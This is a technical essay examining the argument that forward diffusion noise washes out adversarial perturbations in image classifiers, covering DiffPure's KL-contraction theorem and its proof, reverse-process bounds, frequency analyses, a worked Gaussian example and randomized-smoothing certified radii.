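# The argument that forward diffusion noise washes out adversarial perturbations

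## Adversarial perturbations and diffusion models

Diffusion purification defends image classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an image so that the classifier gives a wrong label, although a person would see the same picture. The defence adds random noise to every incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network of the kind that generates pictures), and then passes the image to the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, and justified it with a theorem that the distribution of attacked images gets closer to the distribution of clean ones as noise accumulates.

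### The perturbation and its budget

Most of the experiments on this defence use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An image is therefore a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and a perturbation is a short vector starting at that point.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define the attacker's task by two conditions. The perturbed image must receive an incorrect label, and the perturbation must stay within a fixed size, the perturbation budget. Without the second condition the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The most common budget on CIFAR-10 allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by at most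 8/255 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers adjust this conventional figure to suit the images. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training robust classifiers, keeps 8/255 for most datasets but uses 3/255 for greyscale pictures of tissue, partly so that the distortion does not change the true label.

This small budget is enough to defeat an ordinary classifier completely. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard network, WideResNet-28-10, labels 94.78% of unperturbed test images correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack, is 0%. The attacker usually finds the perturbation by projected gradient descent, which computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, brings any value that has left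 the budget back within it, and repeats.

A limit on each value separately is an l-infinity budget. The other common measure is l2 length, the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The longest perturbation that the per-pixel budget permits moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, and its length is

√(3,072 × (8/255)²) = (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74.

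For comparison, two points picked at random from the space of possible images lie about 22.6 apart. Nie and colleagues also test their defence against attacks with an l2 budget of 0.5. The longest l-infinity perturbation is more than three times that length.

Diffusion models usually represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as a scale from 0 to 1. On the wider scale, the budget per value becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, and the largest l2 length becomes 3.48. Any comparison between the size of an attack and the amount of noise in such a model must use these values.

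### Adding the noise

A diffusion model has two halves. The forward process turns an image into noise by a fixed rule, with nothing to learn. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the rule as an equation for what happens to the image x during a very short time dt:

dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw.

The first term shrinks every pixel value slightly towards zero, which is mid-grey on the −1 to 1 scale. The second adds Gaussian noise with variance β(t) dt, independently for each value. Time runs from 0 to 1, and β(t) controls how fast the shrinking and noising happen. The shrinking offsets the variance added by the noise, so data with a variance of one keep that variance throughout, which is why this version is called "variance preserving".

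Nobody has to simulate the equation step by step, because it has an exact solution. The noised image at time t is

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α(t) is the exponential of minus the total of β up to time t. At the start α is 1 and the image is untouched; near t = 1 it is almost 0 and only noise remains.

The usual schedule raises β in a straight line from 0.1 to 20. Song and colleagues used those values, and *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) confirms both them and the −1 to 1 scale. The total of β up to time t is then 0.1t + 9.95t². At t = 0.1, the setting that Nie and colleagues chose for their main CIFAR-10 test, the total is 0.01 + 0.0995 = 0.1095, and

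α(0.1) = exp(−0.1095) ≈ 0.896.

The original diffusion models used 1,000 discrete steps instead of continuous time, with variances rising from 0.0001 to 0.02 (Lee and Kim, 2023, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*). Multiplying together one minus the variance at each of the first 100 steps gives 0.897, which agrees with the continuous-time description.

With α at 0.896, the forward process multiplies the image by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.322 to each value. The table gives these quantities for other times. Its last column compares the noise in one pixel value with a full 16/255 perturbation of that value, scaled down by the same factor as the image.

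| Time t | α(t) | Image multiplied by | Noise per value (standard deviation) | Noise relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.172 | 2.8 times |
| 0.10 | 0.896 | 0.947 | 0.322 | 5.4 times |
| 0.15 | 0.788 | 0.887 | 0.461 | 8.3 times |
| 0.30 | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 20 times |
| 0.50 | 0.079 | 0.281 | 0.960 | 54 times |

If the input is an attacked image, x plus a perturbation δ, the formula multiplies both x and δ by the same √α. So if the noise washes out δ more than x, it must be because they differ in size and shape.

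### Removing the noise

The other half of the model runs the noising process backwards, using the score, ∇ log p_t(x), which is the gradient of the log density of noised images. Here p is the distribution of clean images and p_t is the same distribution after noise up to time t. At any point in image space, the score points towards more probable noised images, and it is larger where the log density rises more steeply. For a single number with a Gaussian distribution of mean m and variance s², the score at x is −(x − m)/s², which points towards the mean and grows with distance from it.

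No formula exists for the score of photographs, so a neural network has to estimate it. Training is simple in principle. The trainer takes a clean image, adds a known amount of noise, and rewards the network for recovering the noise from the result. The average noise that a given x(t) contains, divided by −√(1 − α), is exactly the score. It follows that a network with the score also has the best guess at the clean image, meaning the average of all clean images that could have led to x(t), weighted by their probability:

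best guess = [x(t) + (1 − α) · score] / √α.

Song and colleagues build on a result that Brian Anderson published in 1982: a diffusion process run backwards is itself a diffusion process, and the score is the only extra ingredient. The reverse process is

dx = [−½ β(t) x − β(t) ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + √β(t) dw̄,

where dt is now negative and w̄ is a fresh source of noise. Each backward step enlarges the image a little, moves it along the score, and adds a small new random disturbance. If the score were exact, the steps infinitely small and the starting points true draws from p_t, the end points would be true draws from p. That is a statement about the whole collection of images. It does not promise that a particular noised photograph returns to the photograph it came from. There is also a version without the fresh noise, an ordinary differential equation that yields the same distributions at every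 time along a deterministic path.

To purify an image, the defender picks a stopping time t*, noises the image up to t* with the closed formula, runs the reverse process from t* back to 0, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure takes backward steps of 0.001, so a stopping time of 0.1 requires 100 network evaluations per image. A large part of the appeal is that neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs training on attacked images, so the defender can protect an existing classifier without knowing what attack to expect. Without such training, the reverse process uses the score of noised clean images even when its input is a noised attacked image.

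In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) still justify the first stage with the original argument that noise dilutes and eliminates the perturbation. The main remaining choice is the stopping time. Lee and Kim explain that the perturbation survives if there is too little noise, while too much noise also removes the image's content.

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

The theorem behind the defence compares p_t with q_t, the distribution of attacked images after the same noise. The literature uses two measures of the distance between them.

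The KL divergence from p to q is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping p and q gives about 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the two coins, the event is "heads", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, so the distance is 0.4. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means some test separates them perfectly. "The classifier answers cat" is also an event, so the distance limits how much the probability of that answer can differ between the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation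 distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

By the data-processing inequality, passing draws from two distributions through the same random process, such as adding noise, cannot increase the KL divergence or the total variation distance between them. For example, if a clerk reports each toss of the coins correctly half the time and otherwise reports a fresh toss of a fair coin, the fair coin still shows heads in half the reports, but the biased one shows heads in only 70%. Total variation falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and KL divergence from 0.51 to about 0.09.

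Consider one pixel value in a clean image and the same value after a full change of 16/255. Before any noise is added, the two values can be told apart with certainty, so the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. Forward diffusion adds Gaussian noise to both. Two Gaussians with equal variance s² and means a distance m apart have a KL divergence of m²/(2s²). At t = 0.1, m is 0.059 and s is 0.322, so the KL divergence drops to 0.017 and the total variation to about 0.07. The noise has almost entirely hidden the change to this one value. However, KL divergence adds up over independent values, and an image has 3,072 of them, so the divergence between whole images can still be large.

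### Fine detail goes under first

Besides the theorem, Nie and colleagues offer a more visual idea. They describe perturbations as "small local structures" in the image and expect the forward process to smooth them away before it affects the large shapes that distinguish a cat from a truck.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light and dark (low frequencies) to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows for CIFAR-10 that natural images have most of their power in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has equal power at all frequencies. The essay *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) reports that the power of a typical photograph falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, and somewhat faster in the sample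 it measures. As the essay describes, increasing noise therefore drowns out the weak high frequencies before the strong low ones.

The value of α at a given time determines how strong a frequency component must be to exceed the noise. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, write the ratio of signal to noise at each frequency as αC/(1 − α), where C is the variance of clean images at that frequency. At t = 0.1 the factor α/(1 − α) is about 8.6, so the noise outweighs every component whose variance is below about 0.12. In photographs, fine texture tends to fall below such a threshold and broad shapes tend to stay above it. The reverse process then has to generate new texture, guided by the shapes that remain.

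Forward diffusion noise covers fine detail in photographs early because that detail is weak, but it does not follow that the noise also covers an adversarial perturbation early. That depends on the perturbation's own strength at each frequency. If a perturbation used the full CIFAR-10 budget and spread its power evenly over all 3,072 components, its average power in each at t = 0.1 would be 0.0035, far below the noise's 0.104. An attacker who concentrated the same total power in about a hundred components would match the noise there. If those components were broad patterns, the perturbation would lie among the shapes that the defence is meant to keep.

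Studies do not fully agree on which frequencies hold most of the power in real adversarial perturbations. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against ordinarily trained classifiers lean towards high frequencies, while those against classifiers with adversarial training (training on attacked images) shift towards low ones. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, compared clean and attacked images across several models and attacks, and found that the damage tends to rise with frequency. This supports the intuition that perturbations are mostly high-frequency, at least for the attacks they ran. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) rejects that as a general claim, arguing that adversarial examples are neither high-frequency nor low-frequency and that their character depends on the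 dataset. In its view, people assumed perturbations were fine detail because they are invisible, and thought the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defences confirmed this.

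## The view that forward noise removes the perturbation

Nie and colleagues prove that forward noise draws p_t and q_t together, and conclude from this that adversarial perturbations end up "washed out". The theorem covers only the forward process, so a complete argument must also cover what happens to the noised images in the reverse process. They discuss that part in only one sentence, but an equally rigorous treatment of it exists.

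### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for a broader class of forward processes than the variance-preserving one. The general form is

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw,

where the drift f moves each image in a fixed way and g sets the strength of the noise. In the variance-preserving case f is −½ β(t) x and g(t)² is β(t). Theorem 3.1 of Nie and colleagues is that, if p and q both pass through this process, the KL divergence from p_t to q_t never rises as t increases, and stops falling only if p_t and q_t are equal. The proof also yields the exact rate:

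d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ g(t)² · D_F(p_t ‖ q_t).

D_F is the Fisher divergence, the squared length of the difference between the scores of p_t and q_t at the same point, averaged over points drawn from p_t. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two scores agree everywhere. The two densities then differ by at most a constant factor, and since both integrate to one, they are the same.

The proof starts from the Fokker–Planck equation, which converts the rule for the movement of one image into a rule for the change of the whole density:

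∂p_t/∂t = −∇·(f p_t) + ½ g² ∇·(∇p_t).

The symbol ∇· stands for the net outflow from a point. The first term describes probability that the drift carries along, and the second describes probability that the noise spreads from crowded regions to sparse ones, much as heat spreads through metal. Because ∇p_t equals p_t ∇log p_t, the two terms combine into one:

∂p_t/∂t = ∇·(h_p p_t), with h_p = ½ g² ∇log p_t − f.

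The density q_t obeys the same equation with its own score, and so with h_q in place of h_p.

The next step is to differentiate the KL divergence, which is the integral of p_t ln(p_t/q_t). The product rule gives three integrals:

∫ (∂p_t/∂t) ln(p_t/q_t) dx + ∫ (∂p_t/∂t) dx − ∫ (p_t/q_t)(∂q_t/∂t) dx.

The middle integral is zero because total probability stays at one. Nie and colleagues mistakenly print a plus sign before the last integral, but this doesn't affect the proof because their later lines follow from the minus sign. Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, give the same proof with the correct sign.

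Now substitute the Fokker–Planck equation for both time derivatives and integrate by parts, which moves each ∇ from the flow onto the other factor and flips the sign. (This requires densities that are smooth and fall off fast at infinity.) The first integral becomes −∫ p_t h_p · ∇ln(p_t/q_t) dx. The last becomes +∫ q_t h_q · ∇(p_t/q_t) dx, and since the gradient of a ratio is the ratio times the gradient of its logarithm, that equals +∫ p_t h_q · ∇ln(p_t/q_t) dx. Together they make

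−∫ p_t (h_p − h_q) · (∇log p_t − ∇log q_t) dx.

The drift f cancels in the difference h_p − h_q, leaving ½ g² times the difference of the scores. Multiplying by the same score difference gives a squared length, so the whole expression becomes −½ g² times the Fisher divergence.

The drift cancels because it depends only on an image's pixel values, not on whether the image was attacked. KL divergence depends on the ratio of the two densities at each point. Moving all the points by a fixed, reversible rule preserves the ratio at corresponding points, so the divergence does not change. For example, halving every pixel value halves the gap between an attacked image and its original, but it also halves the gaps between all the clean images, and anyone who knows the factor can undo it. The contraction therefore comes entirely from the noise, not from shrinking the image by √α.

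A quantity can keep decreasing without becoming small, so the theorem alone does not show that the two distributions become close. They do become close, because both approach the same standard Gaussian. If the attacker moves each image by at most a distance D, the noise turns each clean image and its attacked copy into two Gaussians with a divergence of at most αD²/(2(1 − α)), and mixing over all the images cannot increase this. On the usual schedule, α is about 0.00004 at t = 1. For the full CIFAR-10 budget, where D is 3.48 on the −1 to 1 scale, the bound at t = 1 is therefore below 0.0003. It is far looser at the much shorter stopping times used in practice.

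### Where the identity comes from

The formula for the rate is much older than diffusion models. De Bruijn's identity gives the rate at which the entropy of a single random quantity, a measure of how spread out it is, grows with the variance of the Gaussian noise added to it. That rate is half the noisy quantity's Fisher information, which is the average squared length of its score. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, describe this geometrically as the volume of the region where the quantity typically falls growing at a rate that depends on the region's surface area.

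Andrew Barron's 1986 work on the central limit theorem turned the identity into a statement about two distributions, relating the KL divergence between a distribution and a standard Gaussian to an accumulated Fisher divergence. Siwei Lyu covered similar ground in 2009 and linked it to score matching, the method by which networks learn scores. The 2021 paper by Song and colleagues then extended the result to diffusions with a drift, in the form of a sum over time:

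KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p_T ‖ q_T) + ½ ∫₀ᵀ g(t)² D_F(p_t ‖ q_t) dt.

The original proof concerned how well a diffusion model with a low training loss fits the data, so q was the distribution of generated images. Nie and colleagues reused the proof with q as the distribution of attacked images. The mathematics is sound, but no step of the proof uses the fact that an attacker produced q or that the perturbations are small.

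### A shorter proof in discrete time

Many purifiers use discrete-step diffusion models, for which the Fokker–Planck equation is not available. In *LoRID*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024) give a short proof of the same monotone decrease for these models, using the chain rule for KL divergence. By this rule, the divergence between two distributions over pairs equals the divergence for one member of the pair plus the average divergence for the other member given the first.

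Take as the pair an image at step t and the same image at step t + 1, and apply the chain rule in both orders. If the earlier image comes first, the total is KL(p_t ‖ q_t) plus the divergence between the two ways of getting from step t to step t + 1. The second part is zero, because clean and attacked images receive noise by the same rule. If the later image comes first, the total is KL(p_{t+1} ‖ q_{t+1}) plus the average divergence between the two distributions of the earlier image given the later one. The totals must agree, so

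KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = KL(p_{t+1} ‖ q_{t+1}) + (average divergence of x_t given x_{t+1}).

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the theorem. The proof does not require Gaussian noise or smooth densities. It is a proof of the data-processing inequality, applied to diffusion.

This version also accounts for the lost divergence. In the earlier example of the unreliable clerk, who reports tosses of either a fair coin or one that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The missing 0.42 is the divergence that remains between the two coins' probabilities for the true toss once the report is known. If the clerk reports tails, the toss was really heads with probability 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.75 for the biased one. In diffusion, the divergence lost between clean and attacked images as noise is added remains as a difference in the probabilities of which less noisy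 image produced a given noisier one.

### The way back from noise

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs performs poorly on noised images, so the closeness of p_t* and q_t* at the stopping time t* is of little use unless it survives the reverse process. The purifier applies the same network, the same steps and the same kind of random draws to every input, attacked or not. The same random process therefore acts on both distributions, and by the data-processing inequality it cannot move them further apart.

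The other ingredient is the result that an exact reverse process carries p_t* back to p. Write R for that process. The full chain is then

KL(p ‖ R(q_t*)) ≤ KL(p_t* ‖ q_t*) ≤ KL(p ‖ q).

The left-hand side is the divergence from clean images to purified attacked images. In this form the argument does justify the defence at the level of distributions, because purified attacked images resemble clean ones at least as closely as the noised versions resembled each other, and the noised versions were closer than the original clean and attacked images.

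R uses the score of the clean distribution. If it used the score of q_t instead, the reverse process would carry q_t* back to q and restore every statistical trace of the attack. The defence can treat p and q differently because its network learned only from clean images.

Wu, Ye and Gu come closest to stating this half of the argument. They treat the reverse process and the classifier together as random post-processing, which cannot undo whatever protection the noise has given. They also observe that the reverse process, written in continuous time, is itself a diffusion, so the formula for the rate applies to it too. The divergence therefore keeps falling during the reverse process, at half g² times the Fisher divergence. This decrease depends on the fresh noise added in the reverse process. The deterministic version is reversible, like a drift, so it leaves the divergence unchanged from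 its value at t*.

Wu and colleagues go further and claim that the divergence between purified outputs strictly decreases with longer noising and with each repetition of the whole procedure. The claim about repetition follows from their proof, since each new pass processes the output of the last, but the claim about length does not. Longer noising reduces KL(p_t* ‖ q_t*), the upper bound on the output divergence, but it also changes the reverse process, so the output divergence itself need not fall.

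A real network has only an approximate score. The 2021 paper by Song and colleagues contains what is needed to add the cost of this, although its subject is generation. Its Theorem 1 bounds the divergence from the data to the output of a learned reverse process that starts from some chosen distribution at the final time. Let the process start from q_t* at time t*, and write R_θ for the learned version. The bound becomes

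KL(p ‖ R_θ(q_t*)) ≤ KL(p_t* ‖ q_t*) + ½ ∫₀^{t*} g(t)² E(t) dt,

where E(t) is the average squared error of the network's score at time t. The proof compares whole paths from noise to image. By the chain rule, the divergence between two sets of paths is the divergence between their starting points plus the average divergence of what follows from the same start. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on diffusions with different drifts, gives the second part as the accumulated score error. Forgetting everything except the end of each path can only reduce the total.

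The average in E(t) is over noised clean images, which are the images the network was trained on. The bound does not require the network to be accurate on noised attacked images, so the defence can in principle work against attacks that nobody anticipated.

Pinsker's inequality then turns the result into a bound on a classifier's behaviour. If the right-hand side were 0.02, the total variation distance between clean images and purified attacked images would be at most 0.1. The shares of clean images and purified attacked images that the classifier labels "cat" would then differ by at most ten percentage points.

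### What exact reversal does to one noised image

The chain describes collections of images, but the reverse process also has a precise effect on a single input. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, derive it from Bayes' rule. The forward formula turns a clean image x into a Gaussian cloud around √α · x with variance 1 − α. An exact reverse process retraces the forward one in distribution, so if it starts from a given noised image x(t), it returns a clean image drawn from all those that could have led there, in proportion to their probability. The density of the output is

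proportional to p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)), with y = x(t)/√α and σ² = (1 − α)/α.

Here y is the noised image rescaled to its original brightness range. The factor p(x) is the prior density of the clean image x, and the exponential is a Gaussian in the distance between x and y. Xiao and colleagues state the theorem for a reverse process that starts from the rescaled attacked image, so y is the attacked image. In DiffPure, y is the attacked image plus fresh noise with standard deviation σ, which is 0.34 at t = 0.1.

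Exact reversal can only output images that have positive density under the clean distribution, so it cannot return an attacked image that lies outside that distribution, however close the image is to y. The likely outputs are images that are both common among clean images and near the input. Because the perturbation budget keeps an attacked image near its original, the original and similar images are natural candidates.

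The formula also determines how much influence a perturbation retains. Consider two clean images, x₁ and x₂, as rival outputs, and let the attacker shift the input by δ. The logarithm of the odds between them changes by

δ · (x₁ − x₂) / σ².

Only the part of the perturbation that points from one candidate towards the other has any effect, and more noise weakens that effect. σ² is 0.030 at t = 0.05, 0.116 at t = 0.1 and 0.270 at t = 0.15, so tripling the noising time from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts the perturbation's influence by a factor of about nine. This is perhaps the clearest sense in which noise "washes out" a perturbation of a particular image.

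To see when the label survives, Xiao and colleagues replace the random draw with the single most probable output. The purified image then certainly has the right label if the attacked image x_a satisfies the following condition for every clean image x′ of another class, where x₀ is the original:

(x_a − x₀) · (x′ − x₀) < σ² ln(p(x₀)/p(x′)) + ½ ‖x′ − x₀‖².

When x₀ and x′ are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the condition requires x_a to be closer to x₀ than to x′. A more common original has a larger safe region, and more noise enlarges it further. The purifier may also return a different image of the right class, so the full safe region is the union of the regions around all clean images with that label. Xiao and colleagues argue that this union can extend well beyond the neighbourhood of any one image. The result is encouraging for classes whose images are common and far from other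 classes. If an original is rare compared with nearby images of another class, its safe region is smaller and shrinks as noise increases.

They also consider an imperfect network, and equate the divergence between the exact and learned output distributions with the accumulated error in the score. As stated, the theorem averages that error over all noised clean images. For a single input, it should instead average over the reverse paths that start from that input, where the network might do worse. Averaging over all noised clean images is correct in the bound for whole distributions, which is one reason the argument is stronger for collections of images than for single ones.

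### A worked example with two Gaussians

Suppose each image is a single number. Clean images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker adds 0.2 to every image. Before any noise is added, the KL divergence between the clean and attacked distributions is 0.2²/(2 × 0.1²) = 2, and the total variation distance is 0.68.

After noise up to time t the means are 0 and 0.2√α, and both variances are v = 0.01α + (1 − α). The divergence is therefore

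KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = 0.04α / (2v).

At t = 0.1, α is 0.896 and v is 0.1127, which gives 0.16. The noise has removed 92% of the divergence.

The exact reverse process multiplies the distance between a noised value and the clean mean by 0.01√α/v and adds enough randomness to restore a standard deviation of 0.1. Purified attacked values therefore have the right spread but keep a small offset of 0.2r, where r = 0.01α/v. Noising and reversal each multiply the divergence by r.

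| Stopping time t* | KL after noising | Offset after reversal | KL after reversal | Total variation after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.0026 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

At t = 0.1, β is 2.09 and the Fisher divergence is 0.04α/v², or 2.82, so by the theorem's formula the KL divergence should fall at a rate of ½ × 2.09 × 2.82 ≈ 2.95 per unit of time. Differentiating the expression for the KL divergence gives the same figure. The rate is about 39 at t = 0.02 and only 0.13 at t = 0.3, although β is twelve times larger at t = 0.3 than at t = 0.02. The KL divergence falls fastest early on, while the scores still differ sharply, which suits a defence that stops early.

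In the example, at t* = 0.1, a purified value keeps on average only 8% of its input's distance from the clean mean. A clean value of 0.15 becomes a random draw with mean 0.012 and standard deviation 0.0997, which is almost a fresh sample from the clean distribution. The purifier therefore removes the attacker's 0.2 offset by discarding most of what was particular to the input. The attack is twice as large as the natural spread of the data, so a gentler purifier would not have worked. Photographs vary far more than 0.1 in their broad shapes, so purifying them with the same amount of noise preserves much more of the input.

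### How later work uses the theorem

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem from images to audio in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They built AudioPure, which purifies sound waves in the same way, using a diffusion model trained on audio, for systems that recognise spoken commands. The paper restates the theorem for audio and repeats the proof, including the stray plus sign. The proof needs no changes because it holds whether a coordinate is a pixel value or a sound sample. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that more diffusion steps remove more of the perturbation but also some of the original meaning.

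In one of their tests, an attack with a budget of 0.002 per sound sample cut an undefended recogniser's accuracy to 3%, while the purified system kept 89%. With the noise fixed at five diffusion steps, the purified system's accuracy fell from 82% at a budget of 0.01 to 42% at 0.03 and zero at 0.05. The theorem suggests a decline like this, since in the Gaussian example the divergence left after a given amount of noise grows with the square of the perturbation. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than divergence, and any account in which a fixed amount of noise removes only small perturbations would predict the same pattern.

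Zollicoffer and colleagues, who extended the theorem to discrete-time models, are more careful about its scope. They describe it as removal of adversarial noise at the level of distributions and give separate theorems for individual images. Other papers treat the theorem as the explanation for why the defence works. Lei, Guo and colleagues (2025) design attacks in *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* and have no stake in the success of purification, but they too cite the monotone decrease and suggest that it is why purification is robust.

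In January 2026 Nguyen and colleagues still relied on Theorem 3.1. They write that, given a well-trained model, the theorem implies that purified images come from the true data distribution, but does not guarantee that they keep their original class. They illustrate this with data in two clusters, at 1 and −1, where a noised point from the cluster at 1 follows a reverse path that ends at −1. By the posterior formula, if the clusters are narrow and equally common, and a point noised to t = 0.3 sits at exactly 1 after rescaling, even a perfect reverse process sends it to the wrong cluster 21% of the time.

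## The view that noise protects each image only within a provable radius

The two clusters of Nguyen and colleagues show that a theorem about whole distributions does not determine what happens to one image. Randomized smoothing, a defence older than diffusion purification, deals with images one at a time. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label. On this view, noise defeats adversarial perturbations, but this is guaranteed only for perturbations smaller than a radius calculated separately for each image.

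### One image and its perturbed copy

Take an image x and its perturbed copy x + δ. The forward process turns them into two Gaussians with means √α · x and √α · (x + δ), and both have variance 1 − α in every pixel value. As with a single pixel value, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

KL = α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)).

Let s be the distance between the two means in units of the noise's standard deviation. Then s = √α‖δ‖/√(1 − α) = ‖δ‖/σ, with σ² = (1 − α)/α as before, and the divergence is s²/2. Shrinking the image by √α and then adding the diffusion noise is therefore equivalent to adding noise of standard deviation σ to the original image, as smoothing does.

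For the total variation distance we need the event that best separates the two Gaussians. It is the event that the noised image lies closer to the first mean than to the second. Only its position along the direction of δ matters for this, because in every other direction the two Gaussians are identical. Along δ there are two bell curves a distance s apart, and they cross halfway. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a. A noised clean image lands on its own side of the crossing with probability Φ(s/2), and a noised attacked image lands there with probability 1 − Φ(s/2). The difference is

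total variation = 2Φ(s/2) − 1.

| s | KL divergence | Total variation | Best possible rate of telling the two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 98% |

The total length of the noise is a poor guide to s. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. A perturbation of length 1 is much shorter, but s is still 2, and a good test could tell the two noised images apart 84% of the time. This is because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and the perturbation lies along only one. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, s is about 10 for the longest permitted perturbation.

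### The smoothing radius

Total variation already gives a kind of guarantee. Suppose a classifier gives the right label to 90% of the noisy copies of x. The share for noisy copies of x + δ can be lower by at most the total variation, so the right label keeps its majority as long as the total variation is below 0.4, which allows s up to 1.05.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit, which is larger than the radii that Lecuyer and colleagues and then Li and colleagues had proved for the same procedure. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p. The worst case is the classifier that, among all those with this property, gives label A least often to noisy copies of x + δ. By reasoning like that of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical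 tests, this classifier assigns label A to the points where the density of noisy copies of x is highest relative to that of noisy copies of x + δ, until those points account for probability p. The ratio of the two densities depends only on the position along δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the other label on the side δ points toward and label A on the opposite side.

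In units of σ, the boundary lies at a distance Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Moving the centre of the noise towards the boundary by s leaves label A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s).

This exceeds one half as long as s is below Φ⁻¹(p). Since s is ‖δ‖/σ, the majority label cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Under a perturbation of length 0.4, label A still wins at least 68% of the votes. At length 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and at length 1 the worst-case classifier would give label A only 24%. The radius rises steeply with p. At the same noise level, it is 0.13 for p = 0.6 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. With more than two classes, the general formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up.

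The result holds for every classifier because the proof assumes the worst one. The base classifier can be a network of any design and can itself be random, so a purifier followed by an ordinary classifier qualifies. The result also holds for every attacker, even one who knows the weights, the noise level and the voting rule, because the proof covers every perturbation δ shorter than R. The only thing the attacker must not know is the noise itself, which the defender draws after the attack.

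Cohen and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger radius requires more information about the classifier. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier, the one with the flat boundary, that has exactly the same probabilities at x but a different majority label at x + δ. A real network is rarely that vulnerable in the direction an attacker happens to find, so its true radius may well be larger than R, but the theorem provides no way to tell whether it is.

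### What it takes to compute the radius

No one can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. In the procedure of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier labels 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the most common class, then labels 100,000 more to estimate that class's share. The count gives a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is below one half, the procedure abstains.

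This puts a ceiling on the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, one can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. With 10,000 copies it is 3.20σ, so the certified radius can never reach 1 when the noise is 0.25. This ceiling is why accuracies in tables of results fall abruptly to zero.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images usually used for testing would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) gives this figure as the reason for seeking an estimate of the radius that takes less computation. Predicting a label without certifying it requires far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12%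 of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

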